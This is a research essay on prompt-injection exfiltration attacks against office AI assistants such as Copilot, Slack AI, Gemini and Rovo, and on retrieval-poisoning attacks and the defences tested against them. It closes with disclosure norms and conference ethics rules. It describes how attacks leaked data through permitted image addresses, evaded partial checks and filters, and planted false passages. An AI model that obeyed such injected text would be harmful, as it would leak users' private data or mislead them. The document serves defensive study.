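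Nobody has reported a real theft by any of these methods, which is reassuring, but such a theft would be hard to notice. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, Slack AI cited the private channel as its source and left out the attacker's message. A user who reopened the Rovo chat saw ordinary suggestions about tickets. Gemini gave its user a harmless answer while it copied the meetings. A vendor can search its own server logs for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't verify what it reports.

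### The finders' interest in publicity

Aim, Miggo, PromptArmor and Varonis all sell security products or services, and a well-known attack is good advertising. Aim gave the EchoLeak story to Fortune first. PromptArmor and Varonis follow their write-ups with offers to protect the reader's company.

This probably affects how they describe the attacks more than whether the attacks work. PromptArmor called its Rovo attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objected to the label because the victim has to give Rovo the file and ask it to do something. Varonis advertised SearchLeak's "critical" rating from Microsoft, but the flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, or medium. Aim introduced a new term for the kind of flaw behind EchoLeak, but Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, thought it needed no new name, having seen the same pattern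 in a dozen products. The basic findings are more trustworthy, since the vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws. The main exception is the Rovo attack through files. Only PromptArmor's own account supports it, including the claim that it works with web search off.

Firms that want attention don't always publish early. Aim waited about five months before publishing, and Varonis waited about eight with CoSnitch, perhaps because a serious flaw makes just as impressive a story after the vendor has fixed it and thanked the finder. The desire for publicity probably has more effect on which products the firms examine. Fortune will cover an attack on Copilot, but hardly anyone outside a manufacturer is interested in an attack on its in-house assistant. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks on retrieval systems succeed, or to how smaller vendors respond.

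The reported attacks also mostly involve stolen data, which vendors readily accept as a security problem. However, after demonstrating the theft of a key, PromptArmor used its second demonstration to show that Slack AI could display an attacker's phishing link in an ordinary answer, which is similar to the false help-desk number attack.

### Why similar flaws keep returning

Researchers published at least five attacks on versions of Copilot between June 2025 and August 2026. The attacks kept coming partly because researchers look harder where others have already succeeded. Varonis learned from the Reprompt attack that links could carry commands, then tried the idea on enterprise Copilot and Rovo. The products also share a weakness that none of the fixes removed.

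Gruss and Willison both trace EchoLeak to the way a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. An office assistant that reads email needs the first two to be useful, so vendors have put much of their effort into blocking the many ways it could send data out.

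EchoLeak sent data out by making the browser load an image through a Microsoft Teams address, which Copilot's security rules allowed. A year later SearchLeak, which Varonis found, also used an image, this time through Microsoft's search engine Bing, which the rules also allowed. There is no sign that Microsoft's repair of the Teams route failed, so The Next Web goes too far in suggesting that each new attack got past protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish.

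Several protections also covered only part of the process. In Reprompt, Copilot checked its first request to an outside address for private data but not the second, so an attacker could ask it to do everything twice. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's software made Copilot's answer safe only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft could properly correct these ordinary programming mistakes, but the corrections did not stop the model from following an attacker's instructions, so the next mistake of this kind was exploitable too.

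Filters that look for malicious instructions can miss a request that looks reasonable and is wrong only because of who made it. Google ran a separate model to detect malicious instructions in Gemini's input, but Miggo asked only for a summary of meetings and a new calendar event, which a real user might well want. Aim got past Microsoft's filter by writing the instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email.

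A firm restriction on what the assistant can do may stay effective longer than a filter. PromptArmor says the Rovo leak happened because nothing checked whether Rovo had composed a web address itself before opening it. If Atlassian blocked such addresses, data could not leave that way, however the attacker worded the instructions. The same rule would not have stopped the Gemini attack, which leaked data through a calendar event without anyone opening an outside address. Nor would it stop the false help-desk page, which doesn't need the assistant to send anything.

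## Does publishing a mitigation offset the risk of publishing the attack?

Researchers who publish an attack often publish a mitigation with it, as the Endgame researchers did with their malware gym. Defenders then get something they can use on the same day as attackers. How far this offsets the risk depends on the mitigation, and researchers use the word "mitigation" for very different things.

Some papers report tests of a defence against the attack, while others only recommend a design, which may be good advice but is untested. One easy and plausible recommendation is to tell the language model to be careful with unreliable passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested this instruction on a retrieval system with one poisoned passage per question. The share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42%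 to 55% on another.

Other papers offer only a call for further work. *ToxicRAG* presents a poisoning attack and describes several existing defences, but leaves a controlled test of them for later. This accurately reports what was done, but it gives companies no defence to install.

Even a tested defence offsets the risk only if it still works after attackers have read about it and somebody installs it in the systems at risk. Checking that it still works requires an adaptive attack. The defence also must not use too much computing time or lose too many useful answers.

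### The defences tested with PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG in February 2024, reporting its 97% success rate on Natural Questions and tests of four defences, all of which fell short. Later researchers have built many defences against the attack.

The first defence was to reword each question before searching, so that the retriever might miss texts written for the original wording. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time. The second was to look for texts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns their wording a low probability. But GPT-4 had written most of each planted text, so they read normally, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a large share of the genuine texts. Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because each planted text was worded differently.

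Retrieving more passages helped most. The system normally gave the model five passages, and the attacker had planted five texts per question, so the planted texts could fill every place. With 50 passages, at least 45 were genuine. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41%. However, the model has to read ten times as many passages for every question, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

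Zou and colleagues concluded that the field needed new defences and left them to future work. Their tests still helped defenders, since a company planning to rely on a perplexity filter could learn that the filter would probably fail, but attackers could learn the same thing.

### Filtering the retrieved passages

Much of the later work adds a filter between the retriever and the language model. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts contain unusually many words related to the question and to the attacker's answer. Their filter uses a small language model to answer the question from each passage separately. The filter then measures how densely words from the question and that answer appear in the passage, and discards passages above a threshold. The threshold is hard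 to choose, because a strict one removes genuine passages and a lenient one lets poisoned passages through.

TrustRAG, another filter, compares the retrieved passages and removes groups that are suspiciously similar, then removes passages that conflict with the language model's internal knowledge. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version on 100 HotpotQA questions. With five poisoned passages per question, the number of answers containing the attacker's false claim fell from 96 to 32.

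When one passage was poisoned, 60 answers contained the false claim, both with and without TrustRAG. With TrustRAG, the claim disappeared from 20 answers and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 by hand and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only six of the new failures. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped, but it also caused a few errors that a simple success rate would have hidden.

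Such tests can also make a filter look better than it is, because it can score well by detecting a quirk of the test material. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. At least eight used planted texts that began with the target question, word for word, as texts produced by PoisonedRAG's released code do. In another five, the planted texts differed from genuine ones in length or repeated themselves.

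Kumar and Sahaym measured the effect of deleting only the question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The system still retrieved 93% of the shortened texts. They then ran both versions through their reconstruction of RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025). The reconstruction missed 19% of the original texts and 76% of the shortened ones.

RAGuard's designers had already tested it against two adaptive attacks, in which GPT-4 or a human rewrote the planted texts. Xu and colleagues found that few designers had tested their defences against attackers who knew about the defence. But an adaptive test covers only the changes that the researchers think of, and a simple deletion did much more damage here than the share of the original planted texts that RAGuard missed would suggest.

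Filters also block genuine passages. Twelve of the 21 evaluations do not report how often this happens at the setting the filter would use in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on four document collections, RAGuard blocked about 10% of genuine passages, TrustRAG's first stage blocked 24%, and a method that compares passages for contradictions blocked 42%.

The added computing time varies just as widely. On a desktop processor, RAGuard added about half a second to each question, TrustRAG's first stage added an eighth of a second, and the contradiction check took more than seven seconds. Better hardware could reduce these delays, so the lost passages are probably the more serious problem.

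### Limiting the influence of each passage

A system can also be designed to stop any single poisoned passage that gets through from deciding the answer. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If one passage out of five gives the attacker's phone number and the other four give the real one, the combined answer should give the real one.

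This design makes it possible to prove a minimum accuracy, provided that genuine evidence outweighs the poisoned evidence. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG's guaranteed accuracy is 69–71% on a multiple-choice test and 31–38% on an open-ended one. An attacker who stays within the assumed limit cannot push accuracy below these levels, whatever text they write. Filters that look for suspicious text cannot offer such a guarantee.

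Dahal and Xiong tested a version of the method called KeywordAgg. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, it reduced the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 42% to 20%. But combining the answers helps the attacker once most of the passages are poisoned. With five poisoned passages, 57% of KeywordAgg's answers endorsed the false claim, compared with 3% of TrustRAG's, on the questions where the two could be compared.

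On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, KeywordAgg gave as many answers containing the false claim as the undefended system did. It removed the claim from 15 answers and added it to 15 others. HotpotQA may be a poor match for the method because a model that sees only one passage at a time cannot easily combine facts from two.

Similarly, a company may have only one genuine page that gives its help-desk number, so an attacker who plants two pages has a majority. RobustRAG works better for questions that many independent sources answer, such as those people ask a public search engine, than for questions whose answer appears on a single internal page.

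### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Tracing starts after a system has given a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which helps an operator find the documents that caused a wrong answer reported by a user. RAGOrigin goes through the stored texts in order of their similarity to the question, one small group at a time, and stops once enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text it has examined by how closely it matches the question and how strongly it pushes a language model towards the wrong answer. Finally, it divides these texts into high-scoring and low-scoring sets and treats the high-scoring ones as poisoned.

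Zhang and colleagues tested the tracing tool RAGOrigin against nine attacks, using five question sets. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined, and once the texts it identified were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each case took about two seconds. RAGOrigin is a large improvement on an earlier tool, RAGForensics, which missed 79% to 87% of the texts planted by one of the more sophisticated attacks. The researchers also designed three adaptive attacks against RAGOrigin and report that it withstood them.

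RAGOrigin has the best results of any defence here, but its task is easier than a filter's because somebody has already noticed the wrong answer and reported it honestly. An employee who rings the attacker's number and reads out a password may not realise for weeks that anything is wrong, and removing the page afterwards doesn't recover the password. Tracing is most useful for stopping a planted page from misleading more people.

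*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool designed to find the attacker's answer before the user sees it. TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several retrieved passages. In a balanced setting, it detected 88% of poisoned sets of passages and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones.

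A 13% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If attackers have poisoned the passages for one question in a thousand, then out of 100,000 questions TRACE would catch 88 of the 100 poisoned cases and raise about 13,000 false alarms. In a small test of cases where several genuine documents correctly agreed, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen before a closer check, and have not validated it against attacks that use a single document.

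### Controlling who can write to the store

All of these defences act on documents already in the store. A company could instead control what gets in, by restricting who can add documents, checking new ones before the system indexes them, and recording where each came from. This seems the most natural defence for the help-desk page, but researchers have studied it least. Of the four defences that Xu and colleagues place at the store, only two deal with how documents get in or where they came from. One, D-RAG, decentralises access control and the record of each document's origin. The other uses cryptography to link an answer to the evidence behind it.

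The survey gives no attack success rates for either, so write control is still closer to a design recommendation than to a tested defence. Dahal and Xiong's results provide some indirect evidence for it. In their undefended system, 96 of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the false claim when there were five poisoned passages per question, and 60 did when there was one. A rule that kept an attacker from adding more than one page on a subject would therefore reduce the damage but not prevent it.

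A company can practically control who writes to the document store only when it owns the store. On the open web, even Wikipedia's editors may not remove a false edit in time. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could have maliciously edited 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Inside a company, the main remaining risk is an employee who has permission to edit the page. A record of who made each edit would help the company find that employee afterwards, but the company couldn't use it to check whether the phone number is right.

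### What an adaptive attack does to the defences

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) presents a poisoning attack that avoids the signs many of these defences look for. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA against seven defences and two commercial language models, with ten planted documents per question. The table gives the attack's success rate against five of the defences and the average across all seven, with PoisonedRAG for comparison.

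| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4 mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4 mini | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding passages that repeat the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| RobustRAG | 52.4% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Screening by a language model | 62.8% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| Re-ranking the passages | 61.3% | 56.8% | 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Average of all seven | 44.8% | 61.8% | 55.1% |

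The biggest change is in the first row, where a simple filter that discards passages repeating the question stops PoisonedRAG almost completely but does little against CamoDocs. RobustRAG does poorly against both attacks because ten planted documents can easily outnumber the genuine retrieved documents, which breaks the assumption behind its guarantee.

With three freely downloadable models, PoisonedRAG had a higher average success rate than CamoDocs on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. CamoDocs averaged only 32–35% and about 25% on those datasets, compared with 61–63% on HotpotQA. Both commercial models in the table are small, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. CamoDocs does add an attack that still works against a filter built around the older attacks.

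TrustRAG held up best, so Jung and colleagues measured its side effects. They used NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, which a language model can answer only from the documents it retrieves. Even with no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Without any documents, the model got 3.3% right, so the filter eliminated about 90% of the benefit of retrieval. Changing its main threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%.

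On HotpotQA the loss was much smaller, from 49.1% to 43.7%, but the model could answer 37.2% of those questions from memory, so TrustRAG still removed nearly half of what retrieval had added. Many tests of defences use older question sets like this one, where a filter can discard useful documents with little effect on the score.

A company's internal assistant is much more like NeoQA. Its language model didn't learn the help desk's extension in training, so it can't reliably judge whether a page gives the right one. If the company installed TrustRAG, it might stop most of the planted pages but also leave the assistant unable to answer the questions it was bought for.

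Jung and colleagues call for defences that detect poisoned documents while keeping the useful ones. They have released code for the attack, but the defence that would offset it is not yet available. They acknowledge that attackers may struggle to plant documents where a company strictly controls or manually reviews what enters the store.

### Do attack papers lead to better defences?

Supporters of publication can point to a clear link between PoisonedRAG and later defences. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which presents a filter called RAGDefender, cites the failure of paraphrasing and perplexity detection against PoisonedRAG as a strong motivation. Edemacu and colleagues built their filter specifically for that attack. Public code also gave researchers a common test and let Kumar and Sahaym find the quirk in the planted texts that had made some filters look so good.

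The other view is that defences come too late and then fail. RAGuard and RAGDefender appeared in October and November 2025, more than a year and a half after PoisonedRAG, and attackers could use its code throughout that time. Zhang and colleagues say that more sophisticated attacks often get around the available defences. *RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to continue, since a defence that checks only the surface of a text relies on something the attacker controls. Kumar and Sahaym found the same weakness in their own filter, which they do not recommend as a defence. An attacker who knew how it worked got 98% of poisoned documents past it.

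Both views are partly right, because the defences work much better against people who reuse a published attack than against people who change it. In Jung and colleagues' tests, discarding passages that repeat the question kept the success rates of three older attacks below 12% on every model and question set. Rewording the question in the planted texts didn't make those attacks effective again when a language model checked for repetition. Such filtering protects against the unskilled attackers whom released code helps most, but does little against someone able to design a new attack.

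A later mitigation can offset much of the added risk from releasing an attack's code, but only in systems that use the mitigation. A company has to learn that it exists, add it to its application, adjust the threshold to its own documents and check how many good answers are lost. The published results come mostly from standard question sets, so the company can't use them to predict its own results.

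Mitigations also differ in how much they depend on the details of the attack. Nobody could have built a filter for PoisonedRAG's wording without seeing examples of the texts. But restricting who edits the help pages requires knowing only that a few planted pages can control an answer. A researcher whose only mitigation is advice of that kind could therefore withhold the code with little harm to defenders.

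## What researchers disclose and release in practice

The security firms that attacked Slack AI, Copilot, Gemini and Rovo all told the vendor before publishing. Academic papers on attacks rarely state whether their authors told anyone. Surveys of these papers, their ethics statements and the rules of the main conferences help show whether academic researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure.

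### Eighty papers on language-model security

Lent and colleagues carried out the most direct test. They collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) by searching for "security" together with words for common attacks, such as "backdoor" and "inversion". Sixty date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. To find out whether authors had contacted a vendor, the researchers checked the sections where a paper would normally mention it, then searched the rest for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

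None of the 80 papers clearly stated that its authors had carried out coordinated disclosure. In 41 of them (51%), the authors did not discuss ethics. Authors mentioned possible misuse of their work in only 37% of the papers, and they disagreed about the risks. Some who presented defences wrote that nobody could misuse a defence, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. For 36% of the papers, no usable code was available. Some authors released none, and others linked to a page that had disappeared or to an empty repository.

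Zero out of 80 is less alarming than it sounds, because the sample includes papers that mainly present a defence, whose authors may have had no new flaw to report, and many of the attack papers used models that the researchers had trained themselves. Some authors may also have contacted a company without mentioning it in their paper. Lent and colleagues therefore describe only what the papers report.

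Failing to say whether the vendor was warned is harder to excuse in papers on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI was easy to find and could change its service. Some researchers may have written to the company, but readers can't tell. A student who learned how to publish attacks from these 80 papers would conclude that nobody expects researchers to warn vendors. Researchers in this part of the field seem to have kept their tradition of publishing without notice after commercial products arrived.

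Lent and colleagues describe several obstacles, the first of which is that models are hard to patch. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset, its owners took it offline, but every developer who had trained a model on it still had to decide whether to retrain. Telling those developers was useful even without a patch, because it let them make that decision knowingly.

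Open models are another obstacle, since the organisation that hosts a model may no longer maintain it. Reviewers in language research like to see an attack tested on many models, but this makes disclosure harder because a report to a vendor usually leads to a personal exchange of messages. Adding ten models to an experiment may take only more computing time, but it could leave the researcher with ten more companies to contact.

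Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For an open model, they suggest at least trying to contact the maintainers, the hosting platform or the original paper's authors. They also want researchers to release proof-of-concept code when appropriate and otherwise explain why they haven't, so they count the missing code as a failure to help defenders. The survey's figures don't show how many authors withheld their code on purpose. Someone who favours withholding might attribute some of the missing code to caution, though that wouldn't explain the broken links.

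### Disclosure in research on hacking agents

Research on AI agents that break into computer systems is a newer field. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers on it from 2023 to 2026. Only one paper reports finding a new flaw in ordinary software, and the researchers told the vendor. In the other papers, the agents mostly automated known attacks, so there was no new flaw to report.

Researchers treated weaknesses in the language models themselves very differently. In nine papers, they got around a model's refusal to help with hacking, and none of the nine mentions telling the model's developer. In three other papers, researchers did contact developers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so it was possible to reach a developer. Happe and Cito think researchers don't consider reporting a bypass because they see it as a by-product of the experiment, needed to get the agent running.

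This suggests that coordinated disclosure is the norm for flaws that researchers recognise as vulnerabilities, but very rare for other weaknesses. One software flaw and nine bypasses are weak evidence, but the same pattern would explain much of what Lent and colleagues found. It would also be bad for retrieval systems, because a planted page exploits the normal behaviour of every component, which researchers may not recognise as a vulnerability.

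Half of the papers on hacking agents came with something readers could reuse. Researchers published their code for 21 papers and, for six more, printed the prompts that direct the agent. Researchers said in only four papers that they were withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 papers give no information about whether the code is available.

Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. They were also more likely to include a countermeasure, counting generic advice to defenders (41% against 26%). Authors who release code may expect reviewers to ask about misuse. Whatever the reason, the absence of released code is weak evidence that the authors weighed the risks and chose caution.

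Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, 48% contained no countermeasures, not even general advice. Protections for the researchers' own experiments were much more common. In 91% of the papers, researchers described measures such as running the agent in an isolated test system or having a person approve its actions. These measures prevent accidents in the laboratory, but they don't stop a criminal from downloading the agent later and misusing it.

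Happe and Cito, like Lent and colleagues, could score only what the papers contain, and they call a missing item a gap in reporting, not proof of misconduct. They also had two language models score the papers and reviewed every disagreement, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the results.

### Two ethics statements on poisoning attacks

Neither survey focuses on retrieval systems. Two poisoning papers from August and September 2026 illustrate how authors justify publishing attacks on these systems, but two papers are too few to establish what most authors do.

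*ToxicRAG* is unusually exact about what its researchers have and haven't done. They plan to warn maintainers before releasing a working tool, but say they have not yet completed that disclosure. They ran every test on their own copies of public question sets and planted nothing in a live service. They will label the false passages they release as synthetic, supply the correct answers and, where practical, keep search engines from indexing the passages. That is a sensible precaution because a false passage could mislead a real assistant that found it on the web.

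However, the plan is weaker than it looks, because the paper's appendix contains the full prompts the researchers used to make a language model write the false documents. A reader with access to a chatbot could reuse them today, before any maintainer has heard from the researchers. The researchers also promise to send maintainers their "mitigation findings", but they left testing defences to future work, so it is unclear what those findings would be.

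Maintainers might reasonably question how much the results apply to them, because the main experiments used small collections. For one set of questions, the collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, compared with about 2.7 million in the full version, so a false document had far fewer competitors. A warning would still have some value, but a maintainer would want to see the attack work in a realistic collection before giving it priority.

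In the ethics statement for CamoDocs, the attack that got past many published defences, Jung and colleagues argue that the community needs to know about weaknesses to build better defences. They also say they limited the risk of misuse by using controlled benchmarks. They released their code. They do not say in the statement that they notified anyone, although they tested the attack on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have channels for reports.

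The first argument is reasonable, since companies can learn from the results not to rely on filters that an attacker can evade. The second has the same weakness as the protections in the hacking-agent papers. Using a benchmark keeps the experiment from harming anyone, but it doesn't affect what a reader does with the code. An attacker needs write access to the document store, which limits misuse much more than the choice of benchmark does.

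OpenAI and Anthropic could not have removed the weakness, because it lies mostly in how companies choose and filter documents. Early notice might have been more useful to the designers of the defeated defences, who could have warned users that the defences no longer worked or tried to repair them. Researchers who break an academic defence don't usually think of its designers as vendors, but some companies may have installed it.

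Liu and colleagues, by contrast, notified every AI search service they had tested. Researchers who test a live product have little doubt about whom to notify, whereas those who test on a benchmark don't learn which products are affected, even when the weakness exists in thousands of them.

### What the conferences require

Academics depend on conferences to publish their work, so a conference can make following good advice a condition of publication. Security conferences began to strengthen their ethics rules after a scandal in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, without the maintainers' consent, to study whether anyone would notice. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper for 2021, but it was later withdrawn. Leading conferences then set up ethics committees. That history may partly explain why authors write more about protecting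 people during an experiment than after publication.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to include a statement on their work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, examined the 91 papers on adversarial machine learning accepted that year, 88 of which had such a statement. The statements contained little analysis of harm. In 58, the authors mainly repeated their conclusions or plans for future work. They mentioned harm to security in 23, usually the risk that someone might use a published attack, and considered the ethics of doing the research itself in only five.

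Albert and colleagues focused mainly on the authors' values. In 62 statements, the authors assumed that making machine-learning systems harder to attack is always good. Albert and colleagues disagree, because some attacks protect people, for example by stopping a face-recognition system from identifying them. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, which treats the vendor as the party to help. A researcher who wants to protect people from surveillance has little reason to give the vendor of a surveillance system 90 days to block the method.

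The current rules of four major conferences differ considerably:

| Conference | Ethics | Telling vendors | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Appendix encouraged | Allowed during review; the call sets no duty | Public if possible; authors must explain exceptions |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | Mandatory field, though "None" is a valid answer | Mandatory by the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Release strongly encouraged |
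| NeurIPS 2026 | Mandatory checklist | Authors should follow the system owner's procedure | Enough information to reproduce the results |
| ACL conferences | Mandatory checklist with a question on risks | No question | Questions about licences and documentation; no duty to release |

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the strictest rule on disclosing vulnerabilities. Authors who find one must disclose it by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions, and reviewers may reject a paper because its authors have not done so. The organisers allow a longer wait only in exceptional cases. Authors who present a new kind of attack should also discuss in detail whether others could use it for harm.

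Even this rule has gaps. It covers vulnerabilities in deployed systems, so researchers who publish a benchmark study could argue that it doesn't apply, although the same weakness probably exists in products. It also doesn't guarantee that vendors are warned before publication, because the conference lets researchers post a preprint, an early public version of the paper, during review. Researchers who did this without warning a vendor might still break the conference's general rule against causing needless harm to users.

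NeurIPS (2026) asks authors who expose a vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". In effect, this lets the vendor set the timetable, an arrangement that Google's researchers abandoned after years of slow fixes. It also assumes that the owner has a procedure, but many AI vendors have no reporting channel, and a retrieval assistant may have several owners with different procedures.

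The ACL's rules help to explain the silence that Lent and colleagues found. ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared system for reviewing papers, has a checklist that includes a question on potential risks. The guidance for that question mentions adversarial attacks and dual use, and suggests restricting access to models and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". But the checklist has no question about whether authors told a vendor, and authors may answer "no" to any question if they give a reason.

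Since 2025, the completed checklists have appeared beside the accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so outsiders can see how authors answered the question about risks. If the ACL also asked whom authors had notified and when, researchers surveying the papers would not have to guess whether authors who don't mention notifying anyone had done so.

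For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and of their plans after publication, and to attach an ethics appendix. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), the appendix had to analyse how the work affected different groups of people. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. It expects ordinary papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks.

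Most of the mandatory statements at NeurIPS were padding, which supports this change. The danger is that authors decide for themselves which papers are risky, and many whom Happe and Cito surveyed did not mention misuse even when presenting an automated hacker. Reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. Happe and Cito would prefer conferences to ask what concrete steps authors took to prevent misuse and what harm they were prepared to accept, questions that authors can't answer just by acknowledging that their work is dual use.

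### Time for vendors, and pressure to release code

Much of the wait for a vendor can overlap with conference peer review, which partly answers the objection academics sometimes raise that waiting delays their careers. Authors had to submit papers for the first round of USENIX Security 2027 by 25 August 2026, and final versions are due on 14 January 2027. A researcher who wrote to the vendor on the submission date would have given it 142 days before the final version was due, well over the usual 90, without delaying publication. If the vendor needs longer, the authors can ask USENIX to hold the accepted paper until the symposium opens in August. Waiting is harder for researchers who want to post a preprint immediately, perhaps because they fear another group will publish first.

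Conferences also press authors to release their code so that other researchers can check the results. The pressure is strongest at USENIX. secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* describes an earlier USENIX rule under which an accepted paper could still be rejected if its authors did not share their materials publicly. For 2027, USENIX will still accept a paper only if its authors release any submitted material that can be public. But it allows them to keep something private because of "adversarial risk" if they explain this in a mandatory appendix on open science.

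The *ToxicRAG* researchers could therefore submit to USENIX and still withhold their tool until they had warned the maintainers, but they would have to justify withholding it in writing. Jung and colleagues, who released everything, would not have to justify their decision, because the ethics appendix is now voluntary. An author who is unsure whether to release attack code can avoid some work and some risk of rejection by releasing it. The IEEE symposium's rules are better balanced in this respect because they require a discussion of harm and only encourage release.

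As a compromise, USENIX also asks authors who won't publish their code to give it to reviewers in confidence. Someone outside the team can then check that the attack works, which removes one of the main objections to withholding code. But reviewers may use the code only to evaluate the paper, and nobody else can build on it. A few reviewers working to a deadline would probably not have noticed the quirk that Kumar and Sahaym found in PoisonedRAG's texts.

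Researchers who can't responsibly release their code should consider whether to publish the attack at all, as Lent and colleagues suggest. Often they should still publish it, because companies can take some precautions, such as restricting who edits their help pages, without seeing the code.
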